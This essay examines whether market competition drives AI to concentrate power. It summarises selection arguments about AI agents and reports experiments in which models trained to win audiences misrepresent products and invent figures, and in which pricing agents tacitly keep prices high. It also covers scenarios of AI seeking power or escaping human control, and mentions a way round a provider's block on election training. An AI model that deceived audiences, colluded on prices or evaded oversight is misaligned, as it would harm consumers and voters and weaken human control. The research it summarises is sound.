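# Does competition make AI concentrate power? The argument from market pressure and the case against it

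## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) may change who holds power in a society, and writers disagree about the direction of the change. One argument is that competition leads AI to concentrate power, even if nobody intends it. Firms, armies and political parties that outdo their rivals tend to grow, so the tools that help them do so spread. AI is one of these tools, and it most helps those who already have the most money and computing power. Critics answer that markets also reward products that benefit a great many people, and that competition between sellers passes much of the gain on to buyers.

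Conveyancing, the legal work of transferring property, shows the pressure on a small scale. A law firm that checks property documents by hand while its rivals use AI has to charge more than they do or earn less. Once a few firms have the software, the rest have a reason to buy it even if they don't like it. Wedlake Bell, a London firm, uses a real-estate AI platform called Orbital, which has now launched its own conveyancing firm, and Hymers, of Wedlake Bell, told the Law Gazette that "they are starting to come for our lunch now".

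Managers in other trades describe similar pressure. ITPro's *Microsoft says fear of falling behind is driving an AI arms race* reports a Microsoft survey in which 84% of UK organisations were using AI for competitive advantage, up from 40% in 2025, and almost a quarter of leaders worried about competitors adopting it faster. Microsoft sells AI software, so its figures deserve some caution. In the survey of over 1,000 senior managers behind Tech.co's *Study*, 58% of businesses using AI named pressure from competitors, though they were asked where the pressure came from, not whether there was any. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, published in January 2026, included interviews with firms that neither used AI nor planned to, and most of them still thought its adoption in their industry inevitable. But the UK's statistics office, the ONS, puts self-reported use among businesses with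 ten or more employees at only around 35%, up from around 12% in late 2023, and describes adoption so far as relatively shallow.

A firm can feel pressed to adopt AI without any shift in who holds power. The argument that power does shift has six steps.

1. Organisations that do better than their rivals grow, or others copy them. Tools that raise an organisation's standing therefore spread.
2. Developers respond by building and training AI systems to win.
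3. AI strengthens whoever directs it, and it gives the most strength to those with more money, computing power, data and skill.
4. Leads grow, because an organisation that is ahead can use its lead to get further ahead.
5. Economic advantage becomes political power.
6. Nothing equally strong pulls the other way.

People who make the argument stress different steps. The main source for the first two is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Hendrycks expects companies and countries that resist handing work to AI to lose out to those that do not. He also expects the winners to choose agents (AI systems that act on their own) with few scruples. If one company tells its agent not to break the law and a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent does better because it has more options.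 *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, calls such technologies *fitter* and holds that competition selects them "for good and bad".

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is mainly concerned with steps 3 to 5. It says that companies already use some models they have not released to the public, and that a developer whose AI could do AI research might pull far ahead of everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which companies that profit from replacing people with AI use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and favourable policy makes them richer. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) thinks AI could lead to larger organisations with fewer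 people in charge, because it lowers the wage bill for running a large corporation or government department.

Step 6 is hard to defend, though easy to assume, and 80,000 Hours does not assert it. Its profile lists opposing forces, including regulation and the chance that slower developers catch up, and treats the outcome as uncertain.

Most of the resistance to the argument comes from economists. Some stress creative destruction, Joseph Schumpeter's term for the way new firms and products displace established ones, which gives leading firms reason to fear losing their position. Others stress what buyers gain. Lionel Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, thinks AI could spread knowledge cheaply and fairly equally, and so help consumers against firms, laypeople against experts and citizens against politicians, although he also describes a darker scenario that resembles Orwell's *1984*. The labour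 economist David Autor argues in Noema's *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* that AI, if people use it well, could let many more workers take on decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other elite experts. Myerson, himself an economist, writes that economists have long held that the winners from a new technology gain more than the losers lose, but he finds this less persuasive when it is unclear whether the winners will compensate anyone.

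### Power and its concentration

The field has no settled vocabulary. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post by the writer of the 80,000 Hours profile, says that people have not thought seriously about extreme concentration of power for very long and do not yet agree on how to think about it.

Power here means the ability to get the outcomes one wants, including when others resist. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) uses nearly the same words and borrows the idea from the sociologist Max Weber, who wrote of the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance. The definition is broad enough that a farmer with a better plough gains power even if nobody else can do less as a result, as does a general whose better guns come at somebody's expense.

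Concentration therefore has to mean a fall in the number of people or organisations whose consent or cooperation large decisions require, rather than one party's gain. According to the 80,000 Hours profile, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. Leaders of projects that large have to convince many people that the work is acceptable, or at least worth the wage. If AI did most of the work, they would have fewer people to convince.

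Inequality of wealth differs from concentration of power, though the two often go together. A billionaire who depends on banks, staff, courts and customers is rich but still constrained. Wealth is also much easier to measure than power. *The AI Power Disparity Index* is one attempt to measure power among those who shape AI. It divides power into bases, means, scope and degree, which are roughly what they hold, how they use it, which matters they use it on, and how much effect it has. The index is mainly a design so far, and the paper leaves its exact form and content for experts to settle.

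Stead and Hobbs reserve the phrase "extreme AI-driven power concentration" for cases that meet three conditions: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order entrenches itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. They report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Those shares bear only on the first condition, and even there they show who controls the inputs to AI without showing who can override whom.

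Entrenchment would be a more extreme outcome. A head of state has always needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might refuse an order or lead a coup, but loyal AI systems could make them dispensable. Ordinary people have had leverage because employers needed their labour and armies needed them as soldiers, and automation could weaken that leverage too. The six steps might well lead to noticeably fewer centres of decision without coming close to entrenchment, so evidence for the moderate outcome should not count as evidence for the extreme one.

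### Users, developers and AI systems

Writers in these debates discuss three possible holders of power, often in the same paragraph. Users are the firms, governments and individuals who direct an AI system towards their own ends. Developers build the systems and sell access to them. AI systems could also hold power themselves if they made decisions that no person could in practice overrule.

The interests of users and developers can conflict, as Wedlake Bell found when its supplier became a competitor. A tool might strengthen every firm that buys it while the developer keeps most of the profit. Stead and Hobbs list a version of this as a route to concentration, in which a developer makes its AI widely available, captures almost all of the economic benefit and ends up dominating the economy. A price war between developers would instead leave the benefit with users. Myerson's large organisations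 with few people at the top are users. 80,000 Hours worries about a small set of organisations with access to the best systems, which could be AI companies or governments.

Hendrycks is mainly worried about the AI systems. He argues that competition favours agents that deceive people and seek power, and that humanity could lose control of its future to them. Kulveit and colleagues make the distinction explicit. They observe that the existing debate is often about power in the hands of a small group of humans, and they add the possibility that a great deal of power passes to AI systems at the expense of humans in general. The points in both papers about the pressure to adopt AI also apply to users and developers. The conclusions about the loss of human control are harder to apply to users and developers, because a company that has lost control of its own AI has not gained power from it. The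 six-step argument from market pressure above is mainly about users and developers.

### Concentration and its cause

The claim that AI concentrates power is separate from the claim that market pressure is the reason. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) describe how AI could centralize control even without competition. They start from Friedrich Hayek's argument against central planning, which is that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among the people who do the work, such as the foreman who knows which machine is about to fail, and no planner can collect it. If AI can turn such knowledge into data and process it, it may become better for head office to make decisions that once had to be left to the foreman. A monopoly or a government ministry could make that change as readily as a firm with many competitors.

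Governments can also concentrate power by decree. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, the United States fears that China will overtake it and puts all American AI development under one classified council of officials and company executives. The rivalry in this scenario is between states, and a political decision concentrates the power.

There can also be strong market pressure without concentration. 80,000 Hours suggests that while commercial competition stays high, consumers will get access to smarter and smarter models, which could even out differences in what people are able to do. In a less competitive market, access to the best systems might become very limited. So competition, which drives the danger in Hendrycks's account, may protect against it in this one. An agreement among developers to slow down would help if competition drives concentration, but it could make things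 worse if the problem is too little competition, in which case a competition authority would do better to break up the agreement.

### Competition over a fixed prize and competition that creates value

Much of the dispute is between two pictures of what competitors do. In one, they fight over a prize whose size they cannot change, such as an election, a lawsuit or the top place in a list of search results. Only relative advantage, meaning advantage measured against rivals, counts in these contests, so one side's gain is another's loss. Suppose two law firms share 100 clients equally, and each buys an AI tool that makes its advertising twice as effective. Each still has 50 clients but now pays for the tool, and neither can drop it alone without losing clients to the other. If only one firm can afford the tool, it takes clients from its rival, but the clients are no better served.

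In the other picture, competitors create new value. Suppose a buyer would pay up to £1,200 to have a house purchase handled, the work costs a law firm £900, and the firm charges £1,000. The buyer's consumer surplus, the difference between what the service is worth to them and what they pay, is £200. AI then cuts the cost to £600, and competition between firms brings the price down to £700. The law firm still earns £100, while the buyer's surplus rises to £500, so all of the new value goes to the buyer, who may never have used an AI system.

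Most real uses of AI mix the two. A solicitor can use the same language model to draft a lease and to win a dispute over one. Prices also leave out externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Myerson gives the example of towns that lose many jobs at once. Children there may grow up without working adults as role models, and the damage can last for generations. Neither the firm that automated the jobs nor its customers pay for this.

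Power makes gains and losses even harder to add up, because much of it is relative even where wealth is not. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for an economy in which output grows quickly and people keep considerable wealth and purchasing power, but their share of influence over economic decisions shrinks. An economist adding up consumer surplus would correctly record a gain in such an economy, even though fewer people's consent would matter.

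## How competition selects tools and the people who use them

Step 1 of the argument, that tools spread when they raise an organisation's standing, has the same logic as natural selection. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, quotes the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection from 1970: individuals differ, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. These conditions don't require genes, so law firms can meet them too.

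Firms that use AI for conveyancing may take on more clients and staff while other firms shrink or close, or those firms may start using AI too. Either way, the practice spreads. Selection pressure is this tendency of competition to make some tools, practices or organisations spread and others disappear.

### Growth and imitation

Spread by growth works like compound interest. Let *p* be the share of all conveyancing that firms with the tool carry out. The odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), are the amount of work these firms do for every unit the rest do. If their business grows faster than everyone else's by a fraction *s* each year, the odds multiply by 1 + *s*:

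*p*(next year) / (1 − *p*(next year)) = (1 + *s*) × *p*(this year) / (1 − *p*(this year))

This is a version of what biologists call the replicator rule. A share of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and a share of 50% means even odds, so going from 10% to 50% requires the odds to rise ninefold. If firms with the tool grow 5% faster, that takes ln 9 / ln 1.05, or about 45 years. If they grow 20% faster, it takes about 12. Going from 50% to 90% takes just as long, because it requires another ninefold rise.

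A tool usually spreads much faster through imitation than through the growth of the firms that use it. To grow, a firm has to find clients, hire people and raise money, but a rival can buy the same software in an afternoon. Suppose that each year every firm without the tool looks at one other firm at random and, if that firm has the tool, has a 50% chance of buying one too. Starting from 10%, the share of firms with the tool passes 50% in five years without any firm growing or shrinking.

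The ONS reports that AI use rose from around 12% of businesses to 35% in about three years, which looks like imitation. The odds that a business uses AI rose nearly fourfold, and growth alone could produce that only if AI users outgrew non-users by nearly 60% a year. The ONS also counts businesses rather than measuring their size, so the growth of existing users would barely show in its figures, and almost all of the rise has to come from businesses that took up AI.

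How a tool spreads affects whether it concentrates power. When it spreads by growth, firms that have it take business from firms that don't, and the early users end up larger. When it spreads by imitation, firms can stay the same size, and the tool gives none of them an advantage once they all have it. Fast adoption of AI is therefore weak evidence that its users are concentrating power. To do that, early users would need something their rivals can't copy quickly, or enough of a lead to grow before their rivals catch up.

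### What selection responds to

Suppose a firm can choose between two tools. Tool A earns the firm 10 and gives its customers benefits worth 20, so it creates 30 in total. Tool B also earns the firm 10 but takes it from rivals, perhaps by pushing them down a list of search results, so it creates no net value.

A firm that judges the tools by its own accounts has no reason to prefer A. Competition doesn't favour firms that choose A either, because the replicator rule depends only on how fast users grow, and a gain of 10 produces the same growth whichever tool it came from. With only two firms in the market, B may even spread faster. A firm that adopts A gets 10 ahead of its rival, while a firm that adopts B gets 20 ahead because its rival also loses 10.

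Markets favour broad benefit when a tool's return to its user rises with what it does for everyone else. Customers can make this happen if they can tell which firm uses tool A and can switch to it. If they pay the firm 5 of the 20 they gain, A returns 15 to its user and outcompetes B. Courts and regulators can also make harmful tools less profitable. If the user of tool B had to compensate rivals for the 10 they lose, B would return nothing. Where customers can't judge quality or switch firms, and the losers have no legal claim, competition can be intense without doing the public much good.

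### How strongly markets select

Economists have long debated how closely real markets resemble this picture. Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that selection can work even if firms calculate nothing. He imagined thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. After a while all the cars still moving are on that road, and an observer might credit the drivers with foresight that none of them had. But this kind of selection is coarse, because a firm survives if it makes a profit, even by luck and even if another course would have made more. Alchian also gave imitation a large role, since managers who can't tell why a firm succeeds can still copy it.

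Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter turned these ideas into simulations in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Firms in their models follow routines, or settled ways of doing things. They look for better routines through research or by copying other firms, and the profitable ones invest and expand. Whether an industry ended up with a few large firms depended heavily on how easily firms could copy each other. Concentration was greater when copying was hard, when technology advanced quickly, and when large firms kept expanding instead of holding back output to keep prices up. AI is clearly advancing quickly, but it is much less clear that a leading AI developer is hard to copy.

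In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson studied which factories survive. Most earlier studies measured a factory's productivity by its revenue, so a factory that charged more looked more productive. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson separated efficiency from price by using US census records that gave physical quantities as well as revenue. The records covered makers of 11 fairly uniform products, including concrete, sugar and cardboard boxes. They found that survival depended on profitability rather than on productivity alone. Efficient factories were more likely to survive, but strong demand for a factory's output helped even more. An efficient concrete plant with few customers could close while a less efficient one with loyal buyers stayed open.

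That is close to the choice between the two tools. Demand for a factory's concrete may be strong because it delivers on time and buyers value that, or because the next concrete plant is two hours away. Either helps the factory survive, but the distance does so by giving it market power, the ability to keep prices above cost without losing its customers.

Selection by growth also takes time. A 5% advantage that needs 45 years to win half the market will have little effect if it comes from software that firms replace every year or two. To gain from it, a firm has to keep getting better tools than its rivals. The case for step 1 is therefore a strong explanation of why AI spreads, but a weaker one of why the firms that use it first should end up dominant.

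### Rivalry between states

States compete too, and they may lose more than customers if they fall behind. The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism he called "military–economic adaptationism" in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He returned to the subject in 2025, when he was directing frontier safety and governance at the AI company Google DeepMind. The 2015 paper addressed an old dispute about whether technology shapes society or people shape technology. Many historians and sociologists had come to favour the second view, because detailed studies of how inventions developed repeatedly found people arguing over rival designs. Nothing in the early history of the bicycle, for instance, made its present shape inevitable.

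Dafoe thinks both sides can be right, depending on the scale. At a small scale people have many choices, but competition narrows them over long periods and across many societies. A group can ignore a new technology until another group uses it to gain a military or economic advantage. The first group then has to adopt it or lose resources to the second. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, he answered the saying that technology only opens a door by adding that military and economic competition then forces people through it. The mechanism is of little use for predicting what one ministry or company will do next year, since a single holdout can last a long time before its rivals overtake it.

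Dafoe's examples include farming, which spread across much of the world although the health and welfare of the typical person probably fell for a long time afterwards. It plausibly spread because it feeds more people per acre, so farmers could outnumber their neighbours even if each of them ate worse. Other long trends he mentions are weaker evidence for competition. Transport has become faster, but people want fast transport whether or not they have rivals. Some inventions also come late simply because they are difficult, and Dafoe remarks that it is hard to imagine nuclear power arriving before coal power.

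Technology may also change which kinds of state survive. *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe, extends the idea of competitive pressure to the internal structure of states. Spruyt had earlier asked, in *Institutional selection in international relations* (1994), why the sovereign state with fixed borders won out in Europe over other ways of organising politics, such as leagues of trading towns. Part of his answer is that territorial states standardised things like weights and measures, which helped their economies and so their capacity to wage war.

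*War interaction capacity and the structures of state systems* finds that whether rivalry pushes states towards central control depends on conditions. Competition in sparsely settled systems of states produces larger but more decentralised empires, while in dense systems it produces larger and more centralised states, provided that independence is worth having. Competition speeds up centralisation only where rulers already have reasons to prefer direct rule.

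### Two centuries of adoption

*Technological Change and the International System* (Milner and Solstad, 2021) is the most direct test of whether rivalry speeds the spread of technology. Milner and Solstad followed 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured adoption as the yearly growth in units per person, such as kilometres of railway or number of telephones, and compared it with how concentrated power was among states. Each state's power is its average share of the world total of six resources: population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel output, and energy use. The index of concentration is 0 if all states have equal shares and 1 if a single state has everything.

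They start from a formal model in which firms press a government to block a new technology and consumers press it to allow the technology. The government must also consider disputes with other states. If one side in a dispute is much weaker, it backs down, so a little more technology would make no difference. If the two sides are close in strength, a little more technology may decide the outcome. The more evenly power is spread among states, the more rivals of similar strength each state is likely to face, and the more its government gains by overruling the firms that oppose the technology.

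The data fit the prediction. A fall in concentration from the average to one standard deviation below it was associated with a rise in yearly adoption from 4.26% to 5.6%, or nearly a third. The effect was larger than that of civil war, war between states or a comparable shift towards democracy. It also grew by about 20% when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign threat. However, their main country-level model accounts for only about 9% of the variation in adoption, so the adoption of a particular technology in a particular country depended mostly on other factors.

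It is harder to settle whether concentration or adoption came first, because steel and energy use, which are both part of the index, depend partly on technology. Milner and Solstad got similar results when they left both out. They also used Granger tests to check whether one series helps to predict another after accounting for the second's own past. Changes in concentration helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse.

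The two political scientists were studying a different question, but their second result, that faster adoption did not lead to a more concentrated world on their measure, bears on the argument about AI. The tests looked back at most four years, which is a short time for railways to alter the balance of power. They also covered resources held by states, which may be a poor guide to who has to agree to decisions within those states. The results therefore support the claim that rivalry spreads technology but don't show that the technology then concentrates power.

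Sweden's first railways show how competitive pressure can act on a government. By 1853, members of its parliament had been rejecting state funding for more than 25 years, and attempts to build with private money had failed. Opponents warned, among other things, that railways could spread cholera. Then the Crimean War broke out, and foreign relations came to dominate the parliamentary session. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications, and parliament soon agreed to pay. By the early 1870s, Sweden was spending almost 15% of government revenue on building them. Everyone had known for years that railways could move troops, but the threat had changed. The failure of private investors is one reason to ask later whether states or markets do more to drive concentration.

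If adoption is fastest when power is evenly spread, then competition that concentrated power would weaken some of the pressure that had driven adoption, because the leaders could relax. Milner and Solstad note a similar pattern in research on industries, where firms adopt new technology faster when the top few have less of the revenue. Weaker pressure might slow further concentration, but it would not return power to anyone who had already lost it.

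### Selfish AI and domesticated AI

Hendrycks applies selection to the AI systems themselves. Companies will run many different agents, keep and copy those that work well, and drop the rest, so Lewontin's three conditions hold. He expects the agents that spread to be selfish. He calls a trait selfish if it expands AI's influence at people's expense, whether or not the AI intends this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* points out that, by this definition, an AI behaves selfishly if it helps people build more intelligent AI that they happen to understand less well.

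Much of the shift in control would come from convenience. In one of Hendrycks's examples, a company's AI has spent a year producing successful targeted adverts from detailed instructions. The company now finds it more efficient to ask for another campaign based on what has worked. Such open-ended tasks may later come with access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Selection could also be very fast, because new versions of an AI can follow one another in minutes, while a human generation takes decades. Hendrycks doubts that a few careful developers would be enough to prevent this, since less careful ones would build agents that outcompete theirs.

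In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complains that Hendrycks offers no formal model, although biology and economics have many suitable ones. Cowen wants a model that assumes people will copy and recommend AIs that please them, at least early on, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. It would also assume that people can give AIs incentives to do what their users want, as employers do with staff they can't watch all day. If the AIs do no useful work even with those incentives, he argues, people will stop investing in them.

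A simple example helps show where the two disagree. Suppose an agent will break rules for its user. Each breach earns the user 10, and each breach the authorities catch brings a fine of 50. The user earns more with this agent than with a law-abiding one as long as the authorities catch fewer than one breach in five. Competition favours Hendrycks's unscrupulous agent below that rate and the honest one above it. His paper allows for this, since one of the agents he describes breaks the law only where the fines do not exceed the profits.

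If the agent cheats its own user, say by padding its bills, the user bears the whole loss, has every reason to look for the problem, and can switch to another AI. Cowen's point about people choosing what pleases them is much stronger here. Hendrycks's worry still applies to an agent that is good enough at deception, because it would please its user too. Whether users would notice, and whether training AI to win makes it deceptive in the first place, are both partly empirical questions.

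Boudry and Friederich argue that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum, and that a process can meet all three and still differ greatly from evolution in the wild. They use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations along several dimensions, such as how faithfully traits are copied and how far success depends on an individual's own features. AI development is unusual on several of these. Engineers move improvements freely between unrelated systems, as if a horse could pick up a useful trait from a cow. They also redesign systems in large leaps, while evolution in the wild mostly makes small changes. The most important difference is that people with some foresight decide what to build and what to copy.

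This makes AI more like a domestic animal. Farmers and breeders have selected animals for docility and obedience for thousands of years. Even intense competition among breeders need not make the animals aggressive, because a dog breeder who sells to families does better with dogs that don't bite. But domestic animals can go feral, so Boudry and Friederich accept part of Hendrycks's case. They grant that natural selection could make superintelligent AIs very dangerous if the AIs competed and reproduced without human supervision. A breeder can also select the wrong trait by accident. A developer that keeps whichever AI looks most docile in tests may end up with one that is merely good at looking docile.

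A 2026 paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* has since taken the feral case further. It separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises by itself in open environments. According to Boudry's Quillette piece, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, the three scientists think AI that can evolve might pose risks long before it reaches human-level intelligence. That is plausible, since bacteria have evolved resistance to antibiotics without any intelligence. Boudry agrees that the distinction matters but thinks the ecosystem scenario is further off than they suggest. They disagree mostly about how soon people might lose control over which AIs get copied.

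Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. Living things have to keep rebuilding themselves or die, and natural selection has given them drives that help them do it. A thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water, whereas a river that is drying up does nothing to refill itself. Heylighen thinks language models are like the river. They produce answers for other people and get their goals from users' prompts, so he thinks they have no drive to survive, dominate or compete for resources. He also thinks they absorb human values from the text they learn from. This is only partly reassuring, because people have also written a great deal about ambition and deceit, and users can prompt a model to pursue a ruthless goal.

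The replies to Hendrycks mostly concern harm that AI might do in pursuit of its own goals. Even if they are right and AI turns out to be obedient, people could still use it to harm others, just as domestication made horses safe for their riders but also made cavalry possible. In Cowen's account, users spread the AIs that please them; in Boudry and Friederich's, breeders select the traits they want; and in Heylighen's, whoever writes the prompt sets a language model's goals. The people affected by these AIs have no part in those choices unless they are also customers or can use the law.

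For the argument about power, obedient AI is the more troubling case in one respect, because it would do things for its owner that human staff might refuse to do. Developers could instead build AI that refuses some requests, such as helping to cheat a competitor or rig an election. But a user who wanted such help would look for another supplier, and the developer would lose that customer unless every serious developer set the same limits or the penalties for using an AI without them were high enough.

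## What AI systems learn when they are trained to win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training AI to win over an audience makes it deceptive. They trained two small open-weight language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. They were instructed to stay faithful to the source. A third model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

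### Training on the audience's choices

For each product, the model wrote two pitches. Each of the 20 characters read both, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model in two ways. The simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, discards the losing pitch and trains the model to write more like the winner. The other, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the characters' comments, which, unlike the votes, may show which sentence put a reader off.

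After training, each model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. GPT-4o, a larger model, checked the texts for bad behaviour. The table gives the results for text feedback. A model that gained nothing from training would win 50% of contests.

| Task and model | Contests won | Behaviour | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% |
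| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Figures not in the source | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% |
| | | Populist language | 26.69% | 29.87% | +12% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Figures not in the source | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| | | Populist language | 23.02% | 24.97% | +8% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Figures not in the source | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
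| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Figures not in the source | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |
| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 0.98% | 1.37% | +40% |

Bad behaviour rose in nine of the ten comparisons, but most of the rises were small in absolute terms. Qwen's rate on social media nearly tripled, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation was three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o graded each set of texts three times, and the misrepresentation rate it gave the untrained Llama's pitches ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, a larger difference than the increase after training.

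El and Zou call figures that don't appear in the source "disinformation", which is a strong word for some of them. One post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, gave the death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78. They also counted phrases such as "fight for the people" as populist language, though a candidate can use them sincerely. The sales results include a clearer case of deception. A trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone.

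Winning and misbehaving didn't always go together. Llama's posts won more often after training but contained fewer invented figures. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training but hardly sold any better. The 6.3% gain in sales and the 14% rise in deceptive marketing in the paper's abstract come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

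El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Misrepresentation and populist language again rose on average, but invented figures in campaign statements did not, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The behavior a model learns therefore depends partly on the audience used in training.

People also preferred the trained model's writing. El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions by Llama, one from before training and one from after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description 520 times out of 925 (56.2%), very close to its result with the simulated audience. This is good evidence that the training made Llama more persuasive, but weaker evidence that deception was the reason, since GPT-4o had flagged only 2.6% of the trained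 model's pitches.

The experiment shows that selection for winning can reward deception, at least when the audience cannot check what it reads. The simulated shoppers saw only the pitches, so they could not penalise a seller for inventing details. A real buyer who finds that the watch case isn't silicone can send it back, leave a bad review and shop elsewhere next time. El and Zou accept that real users might penalise fabrication because they can draw on outside knowledge. They also trained mainly small models, and a larger one might be better at persuading people honestly, or at deceiving them without GPT-4o detecting it.

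The experiment also doesn't show anyone gaining power. Each training run took one or two hours on a single chip, so a rival candidate could easily copy it and cancel the advantage, and voters would be left with more invented figures. OpenAI's systems blocked training one of its own models on the election task, though they allowed the sales and social media tasks. A campaign could avoid that block by using an open-weight model, as El and Zou did.

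### How pricing programs keep prices high

Besides persuading customers, sellers can make more money by raising prices, as long as no rival undercuts them. Cartels prevent undercutting by agreement, which is illegal in many countries, but an agreement isn't always necessary.

Suppose two shops each earn £100 a week at a high price. If one cuts its price, it takes customers from the other and earns £150 that week. The other shop responds with a cut of its own, and from then on each earns £60. The first shop has gained £50 once and loses £40 in every later week. Let *δ* be the weight a shop gives to next week's profit compared with this week's. Cutting the price doesn't pay if

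*δ* ≥ (150 − 100) / (150 − 60) ≈ 0.56

Two reasonably patient shops can keep prices high without speaking to each other, as long as each expects the other to retaliate against a price cut. Economists call this tacit collusion. They measure it by comparing the shops' prices with the competitive price, at which neither shop could earn more in a single round by changing its own price, and the monopoly price, which a single owner of both shops would choose.

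In 2020, the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed that simple programs can learn by trial and error to keep prices above the competitive level. Their programs used Q-learning, an older technique that estimates the profit each price will eventually bring and updates the estimate after every round. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices. When one program cut its price, the other punished it with cuts that faded over several rounds.

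The practical danger seemed limited because, as Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) explain in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, programs of this kind needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them. Language models don't need that training. The three researchers had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. They gave each agent both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and told it to pursue long-run profit. They didn't mention collusion, retaliation or even that the rival was a computer.

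Prices consistently ended above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far above. Agents set lower prices when the instructions mentioned that lower prices usually sell more, and earned close to monopoly profits when the instructions simply repeated the goal of profit. To find out why, Fish and her co-authors restarted the experiment from an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars. The agent then raised its price by about 5% of the monopoly markup, so avoiding price wars was at least part of the reason for the high prices.

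The result also held when Fish and colleagues ran the test with a newer model, GPT-5.2, in February 2026. Each unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was 1.47, and the monopoly price was 1.92. The agents charged 1.79 on average. Nobody had trained GPT-4 or GPT-5.2 specifically to keep prices high, and the researchers don't know what in the models' general training makes them avoid price wars. Asking the model would not warn a shopkeeper about this behavior, because GPT-4 replied that it would not help sellers collude.

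But prices do not stay high in every market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran similar markets with the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. Two patient agents charged 22% more than the competitive price. The gap fell to 10% when one agent sought only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to its rival's past prices. Three patient agents charged 36% above the competitive price, four charged 11% and five charged 3%. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made little difference, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

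The number of sellers is not a reliable safeguard, however. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested the cheapest models from four companies in markets with four sellers. When all four sellers used Claude, or all four used Gemini, they captured 72% to 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would bring. Four DeepSeek sellers captured 24%. Four GPT sellers captured none, but only because they overshot the monopoly price and lost sales.

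The information sellers see may matter more. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that language models kept prices high when they saw their rival's prices round by round, but moved towards the competitive price when they saw only summaries of their own profits. Competition authorities can act on this by restricting the sharing of price data. Sellers of several products can also avoid competing by dividing the products between them, as language models did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024).

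### Who gains from high prices

These experiments are the closest evidence that optimising for profit can produce market power. But the seller that keeps prices up often earns less than a rival. When Fish and her co-authors gave the two firms different instructions, the firm that charged less made more money, although both did better than they would have under full competition. In Lee's mixed markets, the model that raised the price collected the smallest share of the extra profit. Bichler and colleagues found that a language model could take 71% to 72% of all profits by undercutting simpler learning programs, though most of that advantage disappeared against programs that made full use of their rival's prices.

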